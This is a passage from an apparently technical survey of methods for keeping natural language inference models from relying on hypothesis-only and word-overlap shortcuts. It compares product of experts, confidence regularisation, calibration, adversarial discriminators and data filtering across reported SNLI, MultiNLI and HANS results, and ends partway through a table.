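Training with the bias-only model also keeps pushing the entailment score up after the main model has found the right answer. If the main model gives entailment 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, the products of the two models' probabilities are equal for entailment and contradiction, and the combined probability of entailment is only 0.49. The upward push on the entailment score is therefore 0.51, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training.

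If 90 of 100 hypotheses with this wording are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral, the bias-only model's probabilities are exactly right. A main model that has not yet learned to use the premise can only learn how often each label goes with the wording. Under product of experts, the pushes in the table (with the matching ones for neutral items) sum to zero over these 100 items, so they do not train the main model to associate "nobody" with any label.

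The weighting methods do not balance the labels as well. After reweighting, the contradictions still carry 49% of the total weight, so some of the cue remains. With γ = 2 they carry only 9%, which would teach the main model that "nobody" makes contradiction *unlikely*. Dividing each loss by b_y would balance the labels exactly. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes this "inverse" weighting in its comparison.

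Confidence regularisation, by contrast, still teaches the main model the right answer to the easy item, but with less confidence. If the teacher gives the correct label 0.95 in both cases, the target for the entailment is 0.94, while the target for the contradiction falls to about 0.42, which still leaves contradiction as the most probable label.

### Tests with planted cues

Clark and colleagues checked these differences by planting cues in MultiNLI. In the first version, a token at the start of the hypothesis indicates the correct label 80% of the time. In the second, it indicates the correct label only 3% of the time, so it effectively rules out one label. In the third, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is informative or random, and the bias-only model receives only the first. They trained a recurrent model similar to ESIM and tested it on items where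 the planted token was random.

| Method | Token names the label | Token rules out a label | Token informative only when marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy term | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

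Reweighting does badly in the second column because the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. The weights are therefore nearly equal and have little effect on training.

Product of experts does worse in the third column, where the independence assumption fails. When the marker shows that the first token is random, the bias-only model is probably wrong, and the main model learns to use the marker to subtract the bias-only model's contribution. When the main model is then used alone, it gives the label named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it 33%. The learned-mixin gives it 34.5% because it learns to set g(x) to almost exactly 0 on these examples.

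He et al. ran a similar test on SNLI, but their bias-only model was a BERT classifier that was given the whole hypothesis and had to learn to detect the planted cue. When the cue was right in 90% of training examples, ordinary models lost about 20% of their accuracy, while the debiased ones lost at most about 5%. The method fails if the cue is right in every example, because the bias-only model then makes no errors and the main model gets no gradient.

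### Results on Hard items

Real cues are less clear-cut than planted ones. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT and InferSent on SNLI against a hypothesis-only model and tested them on the classifier-hard ("Hard") set. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the other two columns and the Hard set's share of the test items, which is about a third.

| Model | Method | SNLI test | Hard | Easy (implied) |
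|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 95% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 94% |
| BERT | Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 93% |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | 92% |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| InferSent | Debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% | 74% |

Every gain on Hard items comes with a loss on Easy ones, and because there are twice as many Easy items, overall accuracy falls. BERT loses roughly one point on Easy items for each point it gains on Hard ones, and InferSent loses much more. Debiased focal loss almost closes the gap between Easy and Hard, but mostly because accuracy on Easy items drops by 18 points. A narrower gap is therefore evidence of better inference only if the Hard score has risen. It rose by between 1.6 and 4.8 points.

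The trade-off looks better for BERT trained on MultiNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used product of experts to raise accuracy on the Hard part of the mismatched test set from 75.8% to 76.8%, while overall accuracy stayed at 83.5%. They submitted only their best model to the test server, so the result comes from a single run.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues tested three methods of training against a hypothesis-only model, running each five times. The first column of figures shows accuracy on the matched development set. The second shows accuracy on the Hard part of the matched test set, from the run with the median score.

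| Method | MultiNLI | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| Product of experts | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy term | 80.5% | 79.2% |

Confidence regularisation does not lower accuracy on ordinary items, but it improves accuracy on Hard ones by only half as much as product of experts does. Product of experts does lower ordinary accuracy, and Utama and colleagues attribute this to the main model getting little signal from examples that the bias-only model solves, which in effect makes the training set smaller. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restores ordinary accuracy, but in a model debiased for HANS it also restores the original poor HANS score.

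### Results on HANS

For HANS, researchers use a bias-only model that takes only word-overlap features as input. The results below are for BERT base trained on MultiNLI. In-distribution accuracy is measured on the matched development set, except in the row marked "test".

| Study | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
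| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | Learned-mixin with entropy term | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.6 → 83.0 (test) | 61.1 → 69.2 |
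| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularisation | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |

The larger gains, of 7 or 8 points, are too big to be chance in studies that averaged four or five runs. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because product of experts scores from 66.3% to 69.2% depending on who trained it, a range about as wide as the differences between methods.

An overall HANS score also doesn't show whether a model improved on entailed or non-entailed items. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy separately for each. Its ordinary BERT got 98% of the entailed items and 27% of the others right, while Clark and colleagues' product-of-experts model got 65% and 71%. The product-of-experts model no longer treats shared words as proof of entailment, but it misses about a third of the real entailments, so part of its gain is a shift in its default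 answer toward non-entailment.

Some of the gain does not come from the bias-only model. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT to match its teacher without any flattening, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, about two fifths of the full method's improvement. Few other studies include this control, so it is hard to know how much of their gains comes from the bias-only model.

A weaker main model gains much less. Clark and colleagues' recurrent model rose from 50.6% to 53.7% with product of experts, and lost 2 points on MultiNLI. The results from He and colleagues, reported as F1 scores by class instead of accuracy, show the same pattern. With handcrafted overlap features, BERT's F1 on non-entailed lexical overlap items rose from 8 to 71, while that of DAM, which ignores word order, rose only from 0.5 to 27. Debiasing removes a shortcut, but the model must still learn a better method,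 and a model that cannot represent word order has difficulty doing so.

These scores all come from models debiased against the shortcut that the test measures. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested models debiased against a different shortcut. BERT debiased against a hypothesis-only model scored about 60.5% on HANS, slightly below ordinary BERT's 61.9%. BERT debiased against overlap gained only 0.1 to 0.4 points on Hard MultiNLI items. Removing one shortcut did not remove the other, a result one would expect from Nie and colleagues' experiments with word-order errors.

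He et al., however, found that BERT debiased against a hypothesis-only model improved on HANS almost as much as BERT debiased using overlap features, and improved more on lexical overlap items, reaching an F1 of 80. They trained debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and ordinary BERT for four, which may account for some of the improvement. HANS scores also vary a great deal between runs, and He et al. do not report how many they did.

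The same model's F1 for entailment rose only from 2 to 7 on the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. If reliance on "not" were the main problem, training against a hypothesis-only model should have helped more. He and colleagues suspect that the added phrase disturbs models in other ways, which fits the earlier comparison of the negation and word overlap tests.

### Bias-only models without a named cue

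All of these methods require someone to have found the cue first. In 2020, two groups tried to avoid this requirement by using a weak NLI model as the bias-only model. The weak model sees both sentences but has too little training data or too few parameters to learn much beyond shortcuts.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, create a bias-only model by limiting its training data. They noticed that BERT, when trained on MultiNLI with a planted cue, learns the cue first. Early in training, it scores almost 100% on items where the cue is right and almost 0% where it is wrong. They therefore train a copy of BERT on 2,000 random examples for three passes, then apply it to the rest of the training set. They chose these numbers so that the model would be about 60–70% accurate on unseen examples and would give more than 90% of its predictions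 a probability above 0.9.

The resulting models depend on the known cues. Ten of them, trained on different samples, scored 72–77% on development items that a hypothesis-only model gets right and only 48–50% on the rest. For an overlap-based split, the figures were 79–85% and 56–59%. Another run failed to learn and stayed at 33%.

Sanh and colleagues limit the number of parameters by using a "weak learner", a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million, which they train on all of MultiNLI. It scores 67% on MultiNLI, 99.8% on HANS entailments and 0.4% on non-entailments, so it almost always follows the overlap shortcut. They examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and the hypothesis nearly always contained a negation. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and the premise and hypothesis mostly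 shared at least five words. They looked for these two cues because earlier work had identified them, so the weak learner may also follow cues that nobody has described.

Both groups used product of experts, among other losses, and got the following results with BERT base.

| Study | Method | MultiNLI | HANS | MultiNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% | – |
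| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% | – |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts, annealed | 81.9% | 66.8% | – |
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts | 81.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

The HANS gains match those of methods that target overlap directly, even though overlap is never specified as the bias. But ordinary accuracy falls by 3 to 4 points, which is about two or more times the loss when the cue is known. A general bias-only model solves more of the training examples, so the main model learns from fewer.

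Each group recovers some of the lost accuracy. Utama and colleagues *anneal* the bias-only output, flattening it by raising each probability to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. In the "nobody" example, 0.90 would become about 0.83 by the end. When they let the power fall to 0 on a paraphrase task, the gains disappeared, so a model can still pick up a shortcut late in training. Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary training loss to the product-of-experts loss, which recovers about 2 points on MultiNLI but loses 1 on HANS.

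The evidence that this method reduces reliance on hypothesis-only cues is weak. Sanh and colleagues' main model did no better than ordinary BERT on Hard items, and with the added loss it gained 0.7 points. The weak learner does use these cues, since it scores only 47% on those items. Its predictions based on overlap may be so confident that overlap dominates the training signal, but Sanh and colleagues did not test this.

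Utama and colleagues also tested models trained with confidence regularisation on four other inference datasets. The versions that targeted no named cue improved on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The version that targeted overlap improved on two and slightly worsened on the other two. These differences are small, but they suggest that a general bias-only model is less likely to replace one shortcut with another.

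Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) simplify the procedure further in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*. They derive the bias-only model from the main model's own shallow representations and train both at once, which removes the separate first stage. They report competitive results on three language understanding tasks.

### When the cue carries real information

He et al. show how much accuracy a main model can lose when the bias-only model uses information that both models need. One of their bias-only models adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. It labels 81% of the SNLI test set correctly. Some of that accuracy comes from cues, but much of it comes from information about which words are related in meaning.

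Training against this bias-only model reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.8% to 84.7% and DAM's from 85.3% to 62.6%. Like the bias-only model, DAM ignores word order, so the bias-only model already captured almost everything DAM could have learned. Training against a hypothesis-only model reduced accuracy by 1.0 points for BERT and 1.4 for DAM, because training against a narrower model discards less useful information.

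A hypothesis-only model can already solve some examples, which leaves the main model little incentive to learn from them. For instance, the main model has little reason to work out why "Nobody is outside" contradicts a premise about two men on a loading dock, because the loss on such examples is small from the start. Clark and colleagues point out that an ideal method would make the main model solve these examples by other means instead of reducing their influence on training. They suspect that this would require control over how the model reaches each answer, which changing the loss alone does not provide.

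Confidence regularisation keeps the easy examples, but if a cue solves most of the training set, most of the flattened targets are close to uniform and the model learns very little from them. Utama and colleagues encountered this problem on a paraphrase dataset in which overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the examples. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the adversarial non-paraphrases only from 10% to 20%, while product of experts reached 50%.

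### Calibration

Several of these losses use the bias-only model's probabilities, so their accuracy matters. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives a label 0.90, that label should be correct 90% of the time. In the example of the 100 hypotheses, the pushes cancelled only because the bias-only model's 0.90 matched the 90 contradictions.

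Suppose the bias-only model had given contradiction a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each. In product of experts, the best main model gives each label a probability proportional to its true probability divided by the bias-only model's probability. From the wording alone, the main model would give contradiction only 8%, so the cue would count against contradiction. If the bias-only model had given contradiction 0.70 and the other labels 0.15 each, the main model would give contradiction 66% and keep much of the cue.

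Xiong and colleagues prove two results for tasks with two labels. First, once the calibration error passes a certain threshold, any further error makes the debiased model worse at recovering the answer that the cue-free evidence supports. Second, the debiased model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the full evidence does.

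For instance, suppose both sentences together make a label 85% likely and the bias-only model gives it 90%. The ratios are 0.85/0.90 for that label and 0.15/0.10 for the other, so the debiased model chooses the other. If the bias-only model had given the first label 75%, the debiased model would have kept it. Overconfidence in the bias-only model therefore causes avoidable errors on ordinary test items.

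The remedy is to correct the bias-only model's probabilities before using them. One option is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single fitted number. Another is Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the model's log probabilities. The table gives results for product of experts with Dirichlet calibration, averaged over five runs of BERT.

| Bias-only model | Calibration error | MultiNLI | Adversarial test |
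|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 9.8 → 4.5 | 82.8% → 84.1% | HANS: 68.1% → 70.7% |
| Briefly trained BERT | 7.4 → 1.5 | 80.7% → 82.3% | HANS: 69.0% → 70.7% |
| Hypothesis-only | 3.0 → 0.9 | 83.2% → 82.7% | MultiNLI Hard: 79.4% → 79.4% |

Calibration improved both scores where the bias-only model had been overconfident, which undercuts Utama and colleagues' advice to make the briefly trained model overconfident on purpose. The hypothesis-only model was slightly underconfident and had less error to correct. Calibrating it strengthened debiasing, which lowered ordinary accuracy without improving accuracy on the classifier-selected Hard items. Accuracy on the pattern-hard set rose from 76.8% to 77.6%, well within the variation between runs.

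Xiong and colleagues also report a suspicious result for the learned-mixin with a calibrated hypothesis-only model. It scored 83.2% on the pattern-hard set, where every strong pattern points to the wrong label, and 80.1% on MultiNLI overall. Ordinary BERT scored 72.6% and 84.2%, respectively. Since the learned-mixin did better on the hard set than overall, it has probably learned to answer against the patterns.

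### Settings chosen on the test

In-distribution data don't help in choosing how strongly to debias, because accuracy on them is usually highest with little or no debiasing. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of their entropy term using scores on the adversarial test set itself, and they call this an important caveat. Their other methods have no such weight to choose.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of tuning. With γ fixed at 2 in advance, debiased focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS. When they tried five values on HANS and kept the best, γ = 3, the score rose to 72.0%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. The 2.7-point gain on HANS is larger than many of the differences between methods. They also tested SNLI models on ten other datasets and found gains of 0.2 to 3.8 points, but they tuned the strength of debiasing on development data from each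 one. Those gains were therefore obtained with some labelled data from the target dataset, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have.

Later studies can also reuse a tuned setting. Clark and colleagues chose an entropy weight of 0.03 for BERT on HANS. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues had no development set for tuning and used the same weight against hypothesis-only cues. The learned-mixin then lost almost 4 points on MultiNLI. Xiong and colleagues took their weight from Utama and colleagues and saw a similar loss. The method's poor in-distribution accuracy with hypothesis-only cues may therefore be partly due to a weight chosen for a different cue.

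It would be fairer to choose the weight on a separate development set in which the cue is unreliable, though building such a set requires knowing the cue. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), a later paper by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, does this for Hard MultiNLI items and gets a weight of 0.1, more than three times the earlier value.

Knowledge of the test can also enter through the bias-only model. The overlap features that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use include whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words and whether it is a part of the premise's parse tree. These features match two of the three assumptions that McCoy and colleagues built HANS to expose. Even without tuning, a high HANS score from a model trained against these features shows that the method can remove a shortcut that someone has already described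 precisely.

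## Removing label information from the hypothesis representation

The methods in the previous section change how much each training example counts. Another approach changes the vector that represents the hypothesis, which those methods do not control. If no classifier can predict the label from this vector, the main model cannot use hypothesis-only cues and has to use the premise.

### Gradient reversal

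InferSent turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v, and a classifier predicts the label from both. Adversarial training adds a *discriminator*, a second classifier that tries to predict the label from v alone. The discriminator learns to exploit any cues in v, while the hypothesis encoder learns to produce vectors on which the discriminator fails. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues write this as a min–max objective, averaged over the training examples:

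min over E and C, max over D: −log p_C(y | u, v) + γ log p_D(y | v)

E denotes the encoders, C the classifier, D the discriminator and y the correct label. The parameter γ sets how much weight training puts on making the discriminator fail, relative to classifying correctly, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training.

*Gradient reversal* trains both sides at once. It places a layer between v and the discriminator that passes v on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −γ on the way back. Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", the label is contradiction, and the discriminator gives contradiction a probability of 0.80. One update then works as follows:

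1. The discriminator's loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22. Its own weights change to reduce this loss, so it would give contradiction more than 0.80 next time.
2. The gradient of the same loss with respect to v shows how v would have to change to make contradiction easier to predict. The reversal layer flips this gradient, so the hypothesis encoder changes in the opposite direction.
3. The classifier's loss changes the classifier and both encoders in the ordinary way. The hypothesis encoder therefore follows the gradient of the classifier's loss minus γ times the gradient of the discriminator's loss.

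The method needs a vector that depends only on the hypothesis. InferSent has one because it encodes the two sentences separately. BERT encodes them as one sequence, so the vectors for the hypothesis's words take in information from the premise at every layer. A discriminator attached to those vectors could predict the label by legitimate inference, and reversing its gradient would discourage that inference. Running BERT on the hypothesis alone would give a vector free of premise information, but BERT doesn't use that vector when it processes both sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore limited their experiments to models with separate sentence vectors. Gradient reversal applies to fewer models than product of experts, and it does not suit the most accurate encoders.

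### Predicting the premise instead of the label

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive almost the same method from a different starting point. They propose training a model to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H)

They treat the last term as a constant. The first term is the ordinary NLI objective, and the second subtracts how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. If a discriminator estimates p(y | H), the result is the objective above with γ = 1.

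They illustrate the idea with a toy task in which the premise and hypothesis are each the letter "a" or "b", and the hypothesis follows if the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis has a "c" added. An ordinary model learns to look for the "c" and scores 50% on test items that lack it. But the "c" does not help a model determine whether the premise is "a" or "b", so the new objective forces the model to compare the letters.

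Adversarial training reached 100% accuracy on this toy task, but only with strong settings. Accuracy stayed at 50% whenever both strength parameters were 1 or less, the range Belinkov and colleagues used for their main experiments on real datasets. They suggest that the toy task needs stronger settings because its cue is so clear-cut.

They also tried a version without a separate discriminator. It replaces some premises with random ones, keeps the original labels, and reverses the gradient that reaches the hypothesis encoder, which penalises the model for predicting the original label without a relevant premise. But a neutral pair usually stays neutral when its premise is replaced, so the method also penalises correct answers. In addition, by Jensen's inequality, the quantity it maximises is an upper bound on the intended objective, so increasing it may not improve that objective.

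### Transfer to twelve test sets

Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on twelve other sets, most of them from Poliak and colleagues' comparison of hypothesis-only scores. The discriminator improved accuracy on nine of the twelve, with a median change of about 1.2 points. Using random premises improved accuracy on only five, but by much more. The table shows six of the sets, along with Poliak and colleagues' majority-label scores.

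| Test set | Ordinary | Discriminator | Random premises | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 27.4% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| ADD-1 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| FN+ | 50.9% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| MultiNLI matched | 45.9% | 47.2% | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| SNLI Hard | 68.0% | 66.3% | 55.6% | – |

The four largest gains from random premises bring accuracy almost exactly to the majority-label score, as would happen if the model gave nearly every item the same label. The model chosen for ADD-1 also lost almost 50 points on SNLI, which left it close to chance. These gains are therefore poor evidence of better inference. The discriminator's largest gain, on SPR, still leaves the model below the majority-label score. Belinkov and colleagues also used labelled development data from each target dataset to choose the settings for that dataset,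 which favours the debiased models.

SNLI Hard should be the clearest test, since it resembles the training data but leaves out the Easy items. But the discriminator lowered accuracy there by 1.75 points, compared with 0.7 points on the full SNLI test set. Given the size of the Hard set, almost all of the drop on the full set must have come from Hard items. Stronger settings increased the gain on SICK to 11 points but lowered accuracy on SNLI Hard by 4.2 points.

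Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the Hard set may have its own cues, a possibility Gururangan and colleagues also raised. A simpler explanation is that the encoder lost information the classifier needed about the hypothesis. Accuracy would fall most on Hard items because their cues don't help the classifier label them.

The benefit also seems to depend on the target dataset having different cues from SNLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored about 10 points above the majority-label baseline on MultiNLI and below it on the other target datasets. When Belinkov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a target dataset, adversarial pretraining on SNLI helped on SICK for most amounts of fine-tuning data but made little or no difference on MultiNLI.

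### Information that the discriminator misses

In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tested whether the trained hypothesis encoder still captured the cues. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. The new classifier came close to the accuracy of an ordinary hypothesis-only model, even though the original discriminator had done poorly.

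Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem when they tried to hide the race of a tweet's author, estimated from dialect and location, from a sentiment classifier. Their discriminator scored 49.0% on a balanced two-way choice, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same design and training data scored 56.0%.

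This can happen because the encoder only has to make the current discriminator fail at each step. Suppose one number in v is positive for contradictions and negative for everything else. Once the discriminator has learned this, the encoder can make it fail by reversing the sign. The information is still in v, and a new classifier would quickly learn to use it. The encoder can also move the information to a part of v that the discriminator does not use, or store it in a form that the discriminator cannot represent.

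The cues are also hard to keep out of v. A classifier trained on vectors from a random, untrained hypothesis encoder scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for the majority label. This is probably because the encoder takes pretrained word vectors as input, and these already identify words such as "nobody". Training left the word vectors unchanged, and Belinkov and colleagues suggest applying adversarial methods to them as well.

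### Many discriminators

Hiding information from several discriminators at once should be harder. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained InferSent models on SNLI against up to 20 discriminators, each starting from different random weights. The loss averages over the n discriminators:

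loss = (1 − λ) L_C − (λ/n) Σ L_Di

Here L_C is the classifier's loss, L_Di is the loss of discriminator i, and λ sets the strength of the adversarial training. Each discriminator still learns to reduce its own loss. After training, Stacey and colleagues froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and recorded the best accuracy.

| Discriminators | Vector size 256 | Vector size 512 | Vector size 1,024 | Vector size 2,048 |
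|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Larger vectors can encode label information in more ways, so removing it takes more discriminators. In ten repeated runs, five discriminators removed significantly more of it than one did at every vector size except 256. A single discriminator could remove more if λ was at least 0.9, but NLI accuracy then fell sharply, which Stacey and colleagues take as a sign that it was also removing useful information about the hypothesis. With 20 discriminators, accuracy did not fall sharply even at the highest λ.

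However, all the classifiers in the table are linear. When Stacey and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on 512-dimensional vectors that had been trained against five linear discriminators, it recovered the label 66% of the time, as often as a linear classifier did without debiasing. A linear classifier on the same debiased vectors managed only 44%. Much of the label information therefore remained, but in a form that a linear classifier was less able to detect. Using non-linear discriminators lowered the non-linear network's accuracy only to 60%.

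The effect on other test sets was modest. Averaged over SNLI and the twelve targets, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with 20 discriminators, 1.6 with one and 1.2 with product of experts. Most of the improvement came from FN+ and SPR, where the model with 20 discriminators gained 12.2 and 13.5 points but still scored below the majority-label baseline. Without those two sets, each of the three methods gained between 0.3 and 0.6 points on average.

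On SNLI Hard, 20 discriminators raised accuracy from 65.7% to 67.4%. The gain was statistically significant, but the resulting accuracy was still below the 68.0% that Belinkov and colleagues reported for ordinary InferSent. Product of experts gained 4.2 points on SNLI Hard but lost 3.9 points on SNLI as a whole. The baselines in the two studies also differ by far more than most of the gains. Ordinary InferSent, for example, scored 25.6% on SICK in one study and 50.6% in the other.

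### Easy and Hard items in HypoNLI

Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training on the Easy and Hard subsets they had built from phrase patterns. They also used these patterns to reweight the training items. Items with a strong pattern count more in the discriminator's loss, which makes it better at finding cues, and the other items count more in the classifier's loss. In the last version below, the weights also change during training, going up whenever Easy accuracy on the development set is at least 15 points above Hard accuracy and otherwise coming back down. All results are for InferSent on SNLI.

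| Training | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Reweighting only | 84.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Discriminator only | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Discriminator and reweighting | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| Discriminator and changing weights | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The strongest version narrows the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard items from 38.3 points to 10.9. But 19.0 points of that 27.4-point reduction come from losses on Easy items, and only 8.4 come from gains on Hard ones. The model gets about 334 more Easy items wrong and 27 more Hard items right.

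The full results imply that this model correctly labels about 82% of the items that are in neither subset. It therefore does worse on Easy items, whose patterns all point to the correct label, than on items whose patterns conflict or that have no strong patterns. A model that merely ignored the patterns should not show this difference, unless the Easy items are harder for some other reason. This model may have learned to treat a pattern as evidence against its usual label. That would not be surprising, since the changing weights push directly towards a smaller gap between the two subsets, whether accuracy rises on one or falls on the other.

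The discriminator also does little by itself. It raised Hard accuracy by only 1.0 point, well within the sampling error for 327 items, and lowered overall accuracy by 2.9 points. Reweighting without a discriminator did better on both measures. Similarly, on MultiNLI the discriminator alone raised Hard accuracy from 54.4% to 54.7%, and the strongest version raised it to 58.8% while lowering Easy accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator disturbs the encoding of hypotheses that contain no cues.

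### What complete removal would cost

If the method worked perfectly, v would contain no information about the label. Nearly all SNLI hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, so v could not encode whether the word was present. The classifier would then be unable to distinguish "Nobody is outside" from "Somebody is outside", however well it processed the premise.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that, on MultiNLI, removing a feature from the representation was effective when the feature was irrelevant, such as a planted "!!" that usually accompanied the neutral label. Removing features that a reader needs, such as negation, significantly lowered performance.

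This may explain why Stacey and colleagues could hide so much label information from linear classifiers without losing task accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen if the information had been removed. The non-linear network's 66% suggests that the encoder kept what the task required in a form the discriminators could not detect.

### Cues in models debiased through the loss

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what remains in BERT after debiasing with methods from the previous section, such as product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation. These methods change only the training loss and do not directly constrain the representation. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test gradient reversal.

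They froze each model and trained a *probe*, here a linear classifier, that used BERT's joint vector for the two sentences to answer a yes-or-no question about them. One question was whether the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "no", "nobody" or "can't". Another was whether every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

Accuracy alone would not show how easily a probe finds the answer, so they also measured *compression*. With balanced data, sending each answer takes one bit if the receiver has no information. The probe learns from growing portions of the data and predicts the next portion each time, and better predictions reduce the bits needed. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a higher value means the probe can extract the answer more easily. The results for negative words on SNLI include the following.

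| BERT | Compression | Probe accuracy | SNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 2.01 | 76.1% | – |
| Ordinary SNLI training | 3.48 | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| Product of experts, hypothesis-only model | 5.23 | 95.9% | 82.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, hypothesis-only model | 5.24 | 95.4% | 82.9% |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as bias-only model | 5.13 | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Ordinary training makes negative words easier to detect, and debiasing makes them easier still. Even the last model, which gained nothing on Hard items, has much higher compression than the ordinary one. For word overlap in models trained on MultiNLI, compression rose from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9. Compression also rose steadily as Mendelson and Belinkov increased γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4. For overlap on SNLI, however, a few debiased models had no higher compression than the ordinary one.

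Mendelson and Belinkov also report that more robust models tend to have more extractable cues. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, with the exception of negative words on MultiNLI. Each comparison covers only six to eight models and none of the correlations is individually significant at the 5% level, so the direct comparisons with ordinary BERT are better evidence.

More extractable cues do not mean that debiasing has failed. These probes predict the cue, whereas those of Belinkov and Stacey predict the label. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that clearer information about negation may be useful to a model. A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe extracts. Showing that requires testing the model's answers, such as its accuracy on Hard items or on items with an edited premise.

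Debiasing does not have to make cues easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that existing methods made cues easier to extract from BERT, but its own method, which works on the model's features, made several kinds of cue harder to extract. For negation, though, it is unclear whether a lower extractability score is an improvement.

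## Changing the training data

Since the cues come from the training data, the most direct remedy is to change the data without changing the model or its loss. This works with any model, but it is difficult to remove the cues without also removing what a model needs to learn the task.

### Deleting items with strong patterns

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues deleted every training item whose hypothesis contained a strong phrase pattern, one that occurs with a single label more often than some threshold. A lower threshold therefore deletes more items. They then deleted further items at random until the three labels were equally common, and trained InferSent, DAM and ESIM on the rest.

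A smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, so they also trained each model on random subsets of the same size and label balance. The table gives ESIM's results on SNLI, with Easy and Hard items selected by pattern.

| Threshold | Items kept | Full test set: random / patterns deleted | Easy: random / patterns deleted | Hard: random / patterns deleted |
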